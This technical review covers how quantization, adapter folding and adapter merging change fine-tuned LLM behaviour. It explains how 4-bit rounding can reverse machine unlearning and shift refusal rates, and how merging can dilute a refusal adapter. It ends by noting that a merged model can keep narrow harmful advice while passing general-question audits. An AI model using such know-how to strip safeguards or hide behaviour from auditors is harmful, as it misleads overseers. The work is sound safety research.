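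In one run with Llama on Banking77, the adapter's score fell from 93.96% to 91.46% with GPTQ and to 55.06% with nearest rounding. The MSE quantizer, which is the one most directly designed to reproduce the weights accurately, failed in every case reported.

The reason is that the base model is itself one of the answers available to the quantizer. Let W be a block of base weights and Δ the adapter's change to it, so that the target is W + Δ. Storing W again gives a squared error of ‖Δ‖². Storing some other block, W + D, gives ‖Δ − D‖². Expanding this expression shows that the base block is at least as close as the alternative whenever

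⟨Δ, D⟩ ≤ ½‖D‖²,

where ⟨Δ, D⟩ is the inner product, which is large when Δ reaches far in the direction of D. If Δ is small and every other storable block is far away, the inequality holds for all of them. The closest block is then the original one, and a quantizer that searches well will find it. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of the Llama model and found that the unadapted block was the best reconstruction for 99.4% of them.

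This requirement differs slightly from the half-step condition, which assumes that the block's scale stays fixed. A quantizer that can also change the scale sometimes finds a closer block even when every weight changes by less than half a step. In the researchers' example, two weights, 4 and 1, have a scale of 1 and change by −0.475 and −0.2375. Keeping (4, 1) gives a squared error of 0.282. Halving the scale makes (3, 0.75) available, with an error of 0.276. However, these changes are very close to the half-step limit, and those in a real adapter are usually far smaller.

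Nearest rounding works much better in MXFP4 because of how that format sets its scales. Each block of 32 weights shares a power-of-two scale, which is usually rounded up so that the largest weight fits. If the largest weight is at the top of the range that the scale covers, a tiny increase doubles the scale, and the quantizer rounds all 32 weights again on the new grid. In gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the adapter doubled the scale in 30.2% of the blocks.

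Li and colleagues tested whether the blocks whose scale had changed explained the result. The model scored 74.6% without the adapter, 92.6% with it running separately and 89.4% after folding. Folding the adapter into only the blocks with a changed scale, which were a minority, gave 89.6%. Folding it into only the others gave 74.7%, so almost all of the effect that survived folding came from the blocks whose scale had changed.

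That disturbance was mostly unrelated to the adapter, with a cosine similarity of only 0.017 to the trained update, yet the model kept 83% of its gain. The folded Nemotron adapter had a higher cosine, 0.26, but showed no clear benchmark gain. On Llama, nearest rounding left about 1% of the update's size in the sampled weights, while 15% to 24% of the gain survived on the three classification tasks. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy. None of these weight measurements can replace a test of the behaviour.

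### Keeping the adapter separate, or making room for it

The simplest way to avoid the rounding is to keep the adapter separate from the low-precision weights. *Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers* (2026) describes how QLoRA, a popular method for training with little memory, does this. QLoRA keeps the base model frozen in 4 bits, converts its weights to higher precision when it needs them, and adds the adapter's contribution at that precision. A related method, LoftQ, chooses the 4-bit base and the adapter's starting values together so that their sum is close to the original model. With both methods, the trained update survives as long as the adapter stays separate.

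Keeping the adapter separate slows the model down. Li and colleagues measured a 5.6% increase in the time to process large batches of prompts and a 24% increase in the time per generated token with small batches, from 116.8 to 144.9 milliseconds. Both figures come from a single run. The slowdown depends heavily on the setup. Tran and Yu report 43% for a larger adapter on a 4-bit base. The serving software also matters. SGLang reports that one of its two adapter implementations is 20% to 80% faster than the other.

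Serving an adapter separately from the base model can also weaken it. Some software rounds the base model's output to BF16 before adding the adapter's contribution, then rounds the sum again. On a small development model, Sandha and colleagues found that this rounding reduced the adapter to 40 to 50% of its strength. In another case, the serving software skipped 80 of an adapter's 232 matrices without reporting an error.

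Whether to fold in the adapter also affects later training. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) folded in the adapter after each training stage for its unquantized models and started a fresh one. For its 4-bit model, it trained a single adapter through every stage because folding was expected to reduce performance. Each new stage could then overwrite what the adapter had learned in earlier ones.

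A developer who needs a single file can convert the 4-bit base to a 16-bit format, fold in the adapter and store the result at 16 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the size from 5.61 to 14.96 gibibytes. The adapter is safe only while the model stays in that format. The base values still lie on the 4-bit grid after the conversion, so quantizing the file later with nearest rounding would delete the adapter, just as the earlier fold did. Quantizing with GPTQ instead would probably preserve most of the adapter's gain, but GPTQ needs sample texts. It is harder to use on mixture-of-experts models, because too few of those texts may reach a rarely used expert.

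Making the update larger is another option. Sandha and colleagues found that an update about four times as large moved the FP8 weights as far as the original had moved the BF16 weights. The 4-bit weights would have needed an update about 100 times as large. The researchers rejected this option because larger updates may alter other behaviour, but they had little evidence for this. On a set of 67 tasks, the released checkpoint solved an average of 52.5 over four runs, while the two later checkpoints, which had moved further from the base, solved 51 and 49 in one run each.

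Stochastic rounding preserves small changes on average without enlarging them. It rounds each weight up or down at random, with a higher probability of choosing the closer value. A change of 1.5% of a step has a 1.5% chance of moving the weight by a full step. Gao and Gao used this successfully in BF16, but only when they also computed the training loss on the rounded copy. In NVFP4, the steps are so large that the added noise can ruin a model. When Li and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to a folded Llama adapter, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two of three tasks.

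### Training through the rounding

Merge-aware fine-tuning rounds the weights during training, so the loss is computed on the model the developer will export. But training relies on gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a tiny change. A tiny change in W + sBA usually leaves the rounded weights unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training with it would never update A and B.

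The straight-through estimator avoids this by including the rounding when the model computes its answers and ignoring it when the training software computes gradients. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute P = W + sBA at high precision.
2. Round P to the storage format, with the scales that the exported model will use, to get W′ = Q(P).
3. Run the model with W′ and compute the loss.
4. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, and treat it as the gradient with respect to P. This gives the gradients sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A, the same formulas as in ordinary adapter training.
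5. Update A and B at high precision, without rounding them to the storage format.

Suppose increasing the BF16 weight of 0.10009766 would lower the loss, and each training step raises its entry in sBA by 0.00005. After four steps the entry is 0.0002 and the stored weight has not changed. After the fifth, the entry is 0.00025, which is more than half the gap to the next BF16 value, so the stored weight jumps to 0.10058594. The next loss includes the effect of that jump. If the jump was too large, the gradient changes sign, and later steps can bring the entry back below that threshold. In a real adapter the entries cannot move independently, because they all depend on the same small matrices A and B.

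The method searches for an update whose surviving part improves the behaviour. It does not increase the share that survives, which was 34% in the Nemotron study with or without it. The method therefore cannot help if none of the update survives. In an early run on the mixed-format release, no value in the 4-bit experts had changed after 105 steps. For the final version, Sandha and colleagues did not train those experts. They trained the FP8 matrices at four times the usual learning rate and adapted some BF16 matrices instead. This improved scores on coding benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

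The 4-bit values did change at the higher learning rate that Li and colleagues used. Folding their merge-aware adapters into the weights lowered scores by at most 0.2 points across four models and four tasks. Training took longer because the software had to round every adapted weight at every step. A step took 1,401 milliseconds instead of 308 on Llama, and 8,882 instead of 4,054 on Qwen3-30B.

The export must also use the same rounding rule as training. When the researchers exported a Banking77 model with Hugging Face's quantizer instead of their own, accuracy fell by 1.04 points. When they rounded every value towards zero, accuracy dropped to nothing, though they found no serving software that does this.

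### Changing only the scales

Some methods leave the 4-bit values alone and put the adaptation into the numbers that accompany them. In NVFP4 and MXFP4, each weight is a 4-bit code c multiplied by the scale S of its block. Scale-QLoRA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains a low-rank correction to the scales:

W′ = c × (S + ΔS), with ΔS = sBA.

Here BA has one column per block of inputs instead of one per input. The codes never change, so folding in the adapter only requires writing new scales.

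The scales are also stored on a grid, so the half-step condition applies to them too. Training the scales at high precision and rounding them only at the end reduced accuracy on Banking77 from 93.2% to 65.6%. Scale-QLoRA therefore rounds the scales at every training step, using the straight-through estimator. Folding then changes nothing, because the exported scales are the ones used in training. There are far fewer scales than weights, so a training step on Llama took only 357 milliseconds.

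A scale correction can only enlarge or shrink all the weights in a block together. This made little difference on the tasks tested, where scale corrections averaged 88.7% on Llama, against 89.0% for merge-aware training. But training was less stable, and two runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 70.2% and 51.8% on a task of writing database queries. The adapter also has to match the storage format. One trained for NVFP4 scales lost 13 points on Banking77 when folded into MXFP4 scales.

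QA-LoRA applies a similar idea to integer formats, which store a scale and a zero-point for each group of weights. Changing the zero-point shifts every weight in the group by the same amount. QA-LoRA restricts the adapter to such shifts, so a developer can fold it into the zero-points without changing the stored integers. The method doesn't work for NVFP4 or MXFP4, which have no zero-points. L4Q is closer to merge-aware fine-tuning because it adds the adapter to the base weights before quantizing and trains the scales and zero-points along with the adapter.

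### From task skills to refusals

These behavioural results all concern task skills: coding sessions, sorting messages and writing database queries. Neither Sandha and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured refusals. The closest case is LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), which describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b to answer harmless prompts it tended to refuse, then returning it to its original 4-bit format. For this last step, NVIDIA recommends a further round of training with simulated quantization to recover lost accuracy. Its comparison for this task uses validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the desired answers but does not directly give a refusal rate.

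The half-step condition also applies to safety training, since it depends only on the sizes of the changes and the base weights. A refusal adapter with entries as small as those in the Nemotron study would lose a similar share of its update. How many refusals it would lose is much less certain, because the weight measurements predicted task accuracy poorly. Searching for the most accurate reconstruction would not protect those refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes the same point about quantizing a high-precision model after training, where reconstruction error does not show when safety behaviour declines.

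The loss is predictably in the direction of the base model. Suppose the company in the example had folded its refusal adapter into a 4-bit release that refused 30% of harmful requests, and that 15% of the adapter's effect survived, as for Llama on Banking77. The adapter had raised refusals to 90%, so the folded model would refuse 30 + 0.15 × 60 = 39%. If the release had already refused most harmful requests and the insurer's adapter had weakened those refusals, rounding would have removed most of that damage, along with most of what the insurer had taught the model about claim letters.

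## Quantizing a fully trained model: what happens to unlearning and refusals

Many developers finish fine-tuning a model in 16 or 32 bits and only then quantize it to 4. A small update can survive this conversion because the weights start between the values that 4 bits can represent, unlike the weights of a model that is already in 4 bits.

### Updates smaller than the rounding step

Suppose neighbouring 4-bit values are a distance s apart, and training changed a weight by d, where d is smaller than s. The weight rounds to a different value only if a midpoint lies between its old and new positions. If the weights are spread evenly between grid values, the chance of this is d/s. A weight that crosses a midpoint moves by the whole step s, and the others stay where they were. The average change is

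(d/s) × s + (1 − d/s) × 0 = d,

which is the trained change.

The pattern of changes looks very different, though. Take N weights that training changed by d each. The norm of this update is d√N. After rounding, Nd/s of the weights have moved by s, so the norm of the stored change is √(Nds). The inner product of the two is (Nd/s) × s × d = Nd², which gives a cosine similarity of

Nd² / (d√N × √(Nds)) = √(d/s).

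If d is a tenth of s, then 10% of the weights move and the cosine is 0.32. The stored change is 3.2 times as long as the trained update, so its component along the update is 3.2 × 0.32, or about 1, times the update's length. The stored model therefore contains the full update, plus changes in unrelated directions that are about three times as large. The Nemotron adapter that Sandha and colleagues folded into BF16 weights had a similar cosine, but only about 9% of the update was left, so the cosine alone is not enough to determine how much of an update survives.

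The scatter does less harm than its size suggests, because a model's output depends on sums over many weights and random errors mostly cancel. *Draw Once* (2026), a study of rounding in reinforcement learning, gives a formula for the remaining error. If an effect is spread over N weights, its relative error is about 1/√(Nd/s), or 0.3% for a million weights and d/s = 0.1. The randomness in that study comes from the rounding rule rather than the weights' positions, but the arithmetic is the same.

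Quantization hides a weight change exactly when the old and new weights round to the same value, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) states. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the common but incorrect claim that a change must exceed the rounding step to show up in the quantized model. In that paper's own example, the step is 25, so weights between −12.5 and 12.5 round to 0. Increasing a weight from 12 to 13 changes its rounded value from 0 to 25, although the change is much smaller than the step.

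Measurements on adapters agree with the derivation. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) used adapters to give models a preference, then quantized the models to 4 bits with HQQ and NF4. The update kept 99.8% of its size along its own direction with HQQ and 99.4% with NF4. The rounding errors of the fine-tuned and original models had a cosine of 0.88 with HQQ and 0.96 with NF4. For evenly spread weights this cosine should be 1 − 6p(1 − p), where p = d/s is the size of the update as a fraction of a step, so the updates were probably around 2% and 0.7% of a step. These estimates are rough because neither method uses a perfectly even grid, but both are far below one step.

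The preference was less stable than the update. HQQ made the models more confident in the preference, and NF4 made them less confident. Rounding left the trained change in place but altered the rest of the model, which turns that change into answers.

### Unlearning that quantization reverses

The best-known case of quantization undoing a fine-tune is machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular text or knowledge, such as private data or a copyrighted book. Zhang and colleagues tested quantization's effect on unlearning with MUSE, a benchmark in which a model trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels must forget them but keep related knowledge.

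The study tested two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original. To protect other knowledge, the study combined each method with either ordinary training on the material to keep (GDR) or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that material (KLR). Across these four combinations, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much of the knowledge as rounding to the nearest value did.

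*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the news articles of about 13% before quantization and 54% after. These percentages match the models' average score for reproducing the articles word for word (7.8 before and 31.5 after) divided by the original model's 58.4. The paper's baseline scores are identical to the 2024 ones, so its figures are a new summary of the old results and not a replication.

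These percentages don't account for quantization's effect on the original model, whose score falls from 58.4 to 34.2 even though it never unlearned anything. Without that correction, the fraction of unlearning retained is (31.5 − 58.4) / (7.8 − 58.4) = 0.53. Subtracting the original model's drop reduces it to (31.5 − 34.2) / (7.8 − 58.4) = 0.05. So nearly all the forgetting that seems to survive is damage that 4-bit quantization also does to the original model's memory of the articles.

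In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) unlearned the same news articles in a separate run with GA and GDR. Quantization caused a smaller but still severe reversal, raising the word-for-word score from 0 to 24.4. The quantized original scored 36.2, which gives an adjusted retention of 0.28.

### Why the forgotten text comes back

Mishra and Mehreen attribute the reversal to how small the update was. The average weight had changed by only 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed. With one quantization scale per weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. They conclude that the quantized model is practically the same with or without unlearning.

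The small size of the unlearning update is not enough to explain the reversal. In a model with 7 billion weights, the remaining 0.06% is about 4 million weights, each of which moved by a full quantization step. According to *Draw Once*, a copy in which 0.05% of the weights changed can still deliver the full effect of a training step. If the weights are evenly spread, the unlearning update should also survive on average.

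Wang and colleagues offer another explanation: the unlearned model sits in a narrow valley of the forgetting loss, so moving the weights slightly in almost any direction brings the text back. If quantization adds an error ε to the weights W, the loss becomes approximately

L(W + ε) ≈ L(W) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the slope and H the curvature. The typical rounding error for evenly spread weights is s/√12, or 0.29 of a step. If unlearning moved the weights by 1% of a step, quantization moves them about 29 times as far. Where the curvature is high, that can undo the forgetting even if the trained update is still there. When the researchers plotted the losses around an unlearned model, the forgetting loss rose steeply in every direction shown, while the loss on the material to keep was much flatter.

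They also tried to reduce the curvature of the loss by simulating rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For GA with KLR, this lowered the 4-bit word-for-word score from 33.8 to 22.2. The score for answering questions about the articles fell from 50.9 to 33.0, and the score for knowledge to keep from 45.8 to 38.9. The result supports their explanation, but the method also changes which weights move and by how much, so it does not isolate the effect of curvature.

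The weights that changed may also have been unevenly spread. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) examines training that writes every weight back to BF16 after each step. Each write discards small changes to large weights, so those weights never move, however long the training lasts. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* reports that in robot-control models trained this way, between 96% and 99.95% of individual weight changes vanished at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a common rate for unlearning. The changes that survive are mostly in small weights. Many of these weights may be so close to zero that four-bit quantization still rounds them to zero after a small change.

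Adding random noise the size of the rounding error, without rounding the weights, would help separate these explanations. If the noise alone restores the unlearned text, the unlearned model was too sensitive to small disturbances. If only rounding restores it, quantization must have removed much of the update. Comparing 8-bit with 4-bit storage cannot separate the explanations, because finer steps both reduce the error and preserve smaller weight changes.

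### Unlearning with an adapter or in all the weights

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning withstands quantization better with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. They used Llama-2-7B and the same benchmark, with adapters of rank 16 to 128 on all linear layers. They merged each adapter into the 16-bit model before quantizing it to 4 bits with round-to-nearest. The adapters' learning rates were 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, whereas full-weight unlearning typically uses 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷.

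The table gives results for the Harry Potter novels before and after 4-bit quantization. Utility is the model's score on questions about the material it should retain. Privacy leakage measures how easily a statistical test can tell that the model was once trained on the novels, compared with a model retrained without them. Its ideal value is 0.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of the novels | Privacy leakage | Utility |
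|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 99.70 → 94.78 | 47.12 → 36.35 | −57.34 → −60.41 | 69.56 → 51.05 |
| NPO with GDR, full fine-tuning | 54.61 → 41.18 | 33.39 → 25.64 | −56.37 → −58.45 | 60.09 → 50.17 |
| NPO with GDR, adapter | 22.67 → 20.30 | 36.63 → 36.64 | −60.07 → −58.91 | 59.65 → 58.10 |
| GA with KLR, full fine-tuning | 0.00 → 0.00 | 34.62 → 23.64 | −24.66 → −25.68 | 62.14 → 44.13 |
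| GA with KLR, adapter | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.00 | −3.67 → −5.86 | 62.19 → 50.30 |

Abitante and colleagues highlight two differences at 4 bits. Utility was 58.10 with an adapter and 50.17 with full fine-tuning, while privacy leakage was −5.86 with an adapter and −25.68 with full fine-tuning. The higher utility is a real advantage under quantization, since the two models scored almost the same beforehand. But the adapter model that scored 58.10 knew as much about the novels as the quantized original did, so it had kept useful knowledge without forgetting the unwanted knowledge.

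The privacy result has little to do with quantization, because the gap already existed at full precision (−24.66 against −3.67) and quantization worsened the adapter's score slightly more than the other. 4-bit storage also didn't bring the novels back in either of the fully fine-tuned models. The experiment therefore shows that adapters can unlearn better and lose less utility, but it provides little evidence about whether they prevent the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found.

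Where adapters do better, the cause could be their low rank or simply a larger update. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, suggests the larger update matters. It trains the original weights of a few selected modules, with no limit on rank, at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. On the novels, this lowered the 4-bit recall score from 75.6 to 16.4 for GA with KLR, and from 66.0 to 0 for NPO with GDR. 4-bit utility also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5 and from 53.2 to 43.2 respectively. But SURE also concentrates the update in a small part of the model, as does the layer-by-layer method of Ranjan and colleagues, so these results do not isolate the effect of update size either.

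Low rank could also help an update survive quantization by concentrating it in fewer directions, an effect the weight-by-weight calculation leaves out. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an update with entries of typical size d has a strength of 1,024d in each direction if it acts equally in 16 directions, but only 64d if it is spread equally over all 4,096. Random rounding errors have a strength of at most about 37s in any direction, where s is the quantization step. The rank-16 update is therefore stronger than the errors once d exceeds about 4% of a step, while the full-rank update requires about 58%. Full fine-tuning rarely spreads its update this evenly, so the real difference is probably smaller.

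Abitante and colleagues did not match the sizes of the adapter and full fine-tuning updates. For a better comparison, researchers could train adapters and full fine-tunes at several learning rates, keep the weights in 32 bits during training, and compare pairs whose updates have the same norm in each matrix. They could also reduce a full fine-tuning update to rank 16 and scale it back up to its original norm. If the original and reduced updates survived quantization equally well, size would be a better explanation than rank.

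### Refusals after quantization

The evidence on refusals is more recent, and most of it comes from released chat models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion weights in several formats, including Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, which are common on personal computers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) studied three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. *Q-resafe* (2025) and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) add results for larger or fine-tuned models.

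| Study | Models and quantizer | Measure | 8-bit change, points | 4-bit change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight small models, LLM.int8() and NF4 | Refusals | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Kadadekar | Up to six models, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M | Refusals, largest change either way | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Kadadekar | Same models, AWQ / GPTQ | Refusals, largest change either way | – | 56.8 / 51.4 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, nearest rounding | Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −1.3 | −10.3 |
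| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, nearest rounding | Continuing a harmful answer already begun | +0.7 | +6.2 |
| *Q-resafe* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AWQ | Harmful answers | +9.3 | +12.6 |
| *Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit integers | Refusals of harmful medical requests | – | −6.6 |

At 8 bits, average refusal rates usually stay close to the original. The main exception is *Q-resafe*, which measured harmful answers under an attack that varies how the model samples its words. At 4 bits, refusal rates can rise or fall, depending heavily on the quantizer. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut Llama-3.2-1B's refusals by 62 points, while Abbas and colleagues, also using AdvBench prompts, found that NF4 changed them by only 0.4 points on the same model. On Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions refused 21 to 23 points less often. Kaya's versions of the same model, tested on different prompts, showed no such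 loss. Some of these gaps may come from faulty conversions. Kaya had to discard one GPTQ model because its language ability had collapsed.

Kaya also ran the noise test that the unlearning studies lack. The quantized model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the 4-bit rounding error. Kaya shuffled the entries of E within small groups, replaced E with random noise of the same size, reversed its sign, and scaled it to half and twice its size. Across six random versions, the average change in behaviour was close to zero for both Llama and Qwen. Reversing the sign of E reversed the direction of the estimated change, and scaling E scaled the change almost in proportion. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding error, rather than refusals being weakened by any disturbance of that size.

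Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance did not mean that it had become better at recognizing harm. Ordinary quality checks would have missed the change. At half the rounding error, how well the model predicted text barely changed, yet it already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. Kadadekar likewise found nine quantized versions in which refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved.

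The grader can also introduce error. Using a corrected keyword detector, Abbas and colleagues measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals after 4-bit quantization, but calibration against human labels reduced the estimate to 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points because some of the lost refusals became harmless answers. These estimates assume that the detector's errors are similar before and after quantization, but the human-labelled sample was too small to confirm this.

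For fine-tuned models, the training data can matter more than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* tested 8-bit models fine-tuned with QLoRA and found a harmful-answer rate of 41.7% after training on ordinary conversations, but 76.7% and 83.2% after training on two datasets built from harmful requests. In the clinical study, the medical models Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B refused only 10.2% and 30.9% of harmful requests before any quantization. Quantization can also be a repair step. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts fine-tuned models while quantizing them to 8 bits, and reports an average harmful-answer rate of 7.6%, about 5 points below the best alternative it tested.

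Most of these figures have no control without the fine-tune, so they measure a model's total refusals rather than the share that a particular fine-tune added.

### Why some adapters vanish and others survive

Rounding erases adapters in some reports, while adapters survive 4-bit storage in others, mostly because the starting weights differ. Nearest rounding usually erases small changes to a base model whose weights are already on the rounding grid, but it preserves the average effect of small changes to a high-precision model. Larger updates survive better in both cases. When Sandha and colleagues merged earlier, smaller versions of their adapter into BF16 weights, only 7% to 9% of the update's norm survived, compared with 34% for the released version.

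GPTQ's success with 4-bit base models is consistent with the same rounding arithmetic. GPTQ carries rounding errors over to later weights, so changes too small to survive rounding alone can add up until one of those weights crosses the midpoint between two quantized values.

A developer who folds an adapter into a BF16 model and then quantizes it rounds the weights twice. The first rounding, when the folded model is saved in BF16, can erase a very small update before 4-bit quantization begins. Keeping the sum W + sBA in 32 bits and quantizing it directly avoids that loss. A developer who wants their refusals in a 4-bit model should therefore start from the original 16-bit release, but they then lose any extra training the vendor did to restore accuracy in its own 4-bit release, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron.

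## Combining several adapters in one model

A refusal adapter that still works after folding and quantization can lose its effect when another adapter is added. The insurer could run its claim-letter adapter alongside the refusal adapter, add both updates to the base weights, or use a merging program that combines them differently. The choice determines how much of each update ends up in the model.

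### Running, adding and averaging

If the serving software runs both adapters on the same weight matrix, the layer computes

Wx + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x = (W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂)x.

The right-hand side is a merge with both coefficients set to 1. The equality holds at every layer, so a model with both adapters active is identical to the merged model apart from rounding, and the adapters interfere with each other exactly as they would after merging.

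Averaging sets both coefficients to ½, which halves each update. The refusal adapter would lose half its strength even if the insurer's adapter did nothing.

Averaging the A and B matrices separately is a mistake, because the adapter's effect depends on their product. Leaving out the scales, it gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each trained update now has a quarter of its original strength, and two untrained cross terms appear. B₁A₂ produces the refusal adapter's output on inputs that the insurer's adapter detects, so an ordinary claim letter could trigger a refusal. B₂A₁ produces the letter-writing output on harmful requests.

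Flipping the sign of every number in both A and B leaves their product BA unchanged, so an adapter and its flipped copy have the same effect. In this extreme case, averaging the two products gives the original update, but averaging the A matrices and B matrices separately gives zero.

### How two updates interfere

Two rank-1 adapters are enough to show interference. The refusal adapter has an input direction a₁ and an output vector b₁, and the insurer's has a₂ and b₂. On an input x, the two together add

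(a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂.

Suppose every vector has two numbers, and the first number of the output pushes the model towards refusal while the second pushes it towards a formal letter style. Let a₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (−1.5, 1). For a harmful request x = (1, 0), the sum is

1 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1.5, 1) = (1.1, 0.6).

The push towards refusal has fallen from 2 to 1.1. If the model refuses whenever the push exceeds 1, it still refuses, but only just. Averaging the adapters would halve the push to 0.55, and the model would comply.

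The loss occurs only because the insurer's adapter both responds to the harmful request and produces an output that opposes refusal. If a₂ were (0, 1), the adapter would not respond to this request, and if b₂ were (0, 1), it would respond without opposing refusal. Either change would keep the push at 2.

Developers sometimes predict interference by comparing the updates themselves. The cosine similarity of two rank-1 updates is the cosine between their input directions multiplied by the cosine between their output vectors. Two updates can still interfere when this similarity is zero, as it is with a₂ = (0, 1). For example, a request for help with a fraudulent claim might contain both features, so that x = (1, 1). The push is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model complies.

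*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* lists this case as a conflict, noting that an adapter can shift the model's internal state on another adapter's inputs even if their updates are almost orthogonal. It also lists the opposite problem, in which two similar updates add up to roughly double the intended strength and harm general instruction following. Because merging often harms one adapter more than the other, the paper defines retention separately for each adapter in a pair. Its retention figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs, so they do not show how well real safety adapters keep their behaviour when merged.

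### What merging rules do to a small update

A refusal update may be much smaller than the update it is merged with. The table shows how three common merging rules combine a small refusal update with a larger one from the insurer at four weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal update | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Insurer's update | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
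| Task arithmetic, both at 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.055 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| TIES, keeping half of each update | −0.10 | −0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| DARE, one random draw, both at 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |

Task arithmetic is the weighted sum described earlier. It shrinks small and large entries in the same proportion. Where the updates have opposite signs, as at weight 1, they partly cancel and the result takes the sign of the larger one.

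TIES tries to resolve such disagreements in three steps:

1. Within each update, keep only a chosen share of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have this sign and discard the others.

TIES ranks entries only against others in the same update, so step 1 trims a uniformly small refusal update no more than a large one. The risk to the small update comes in step 2, because the larger update sets the sign wherever the two conflict. In the table, this removes the refusal update's largest entry.

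DARE sets a random fraction p of each update's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p before adding the updates together. Each entry keeps its value on average, whatever its size. This preserves small updates, as stochastic rounding does, but adds noise. DARE does not resolve conflicts between updates, though it makes them less frequent because two sparse updates are less likely to change the same weight. Some developers then apply the TIES sign rule (DARE-TIES), which again puts small updates at a disadvantage.

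KnOTS addresses a different difficulty. Two adapters can express related changes in different bases, so comparing them one weight at a time may be misleading. KnOTS places the updates side by side and factors them with a singular value decomposition:

[ΔW₁ ΔW₂] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ V₂ᵀ].

U contains the output directions that both adapters share, Σ contains their strengths, and V₁ and V₂ describe how each adapter uses them. The developer merges V₁ and V₂ with a rule such as TIES and multiplies the result by UΣ. Plain addition gives UΣ(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, the same result as without KnOTS. KnOTS therefore changes the result only if the rule trims entries or chooses signs. A small update also has small entries in its V, so a larger update can still outweigh it.

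### Trained behaviours and their side effects

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how quickly a behaviour fades as another adapter makes up a larger share of the merge. They used model organisms with adapters trained on a narrow behaviour, giving bad medical or risky financial advice. Such training also produces emergent misalignment, a broader behaviour that was not directly trained, in which the model gives harmful answers to unrelated general questions.

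The researchers mixed each adapter with a benign one of matched size, using coefficients that added up to 1. For the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, broad misalignment fell much faster than the adapter's coefficient. Retention was 78% at a coefficient of 0.9, 37% at 0.7, 10% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.5, which is an ordinary average. The researchers did not measure refusals, but the result suggests that a refusal adapter mixed in at half strength may not keep half of its refusals.

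When an adapter was merged with a benign one, the narrow behaviour it was trained on survived better than the broad misalignment that emerged from that training. At a coefficient of 0.6, the medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four adapters tested at seven mixing levels each, the narrow behaviour kept a significantly larger share in 22 of the 28 cases, and the reverse never occurred. The count was the same with two other benign partners on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and asks only general questions could find nothing wrong while the model still gives bad medical advice.

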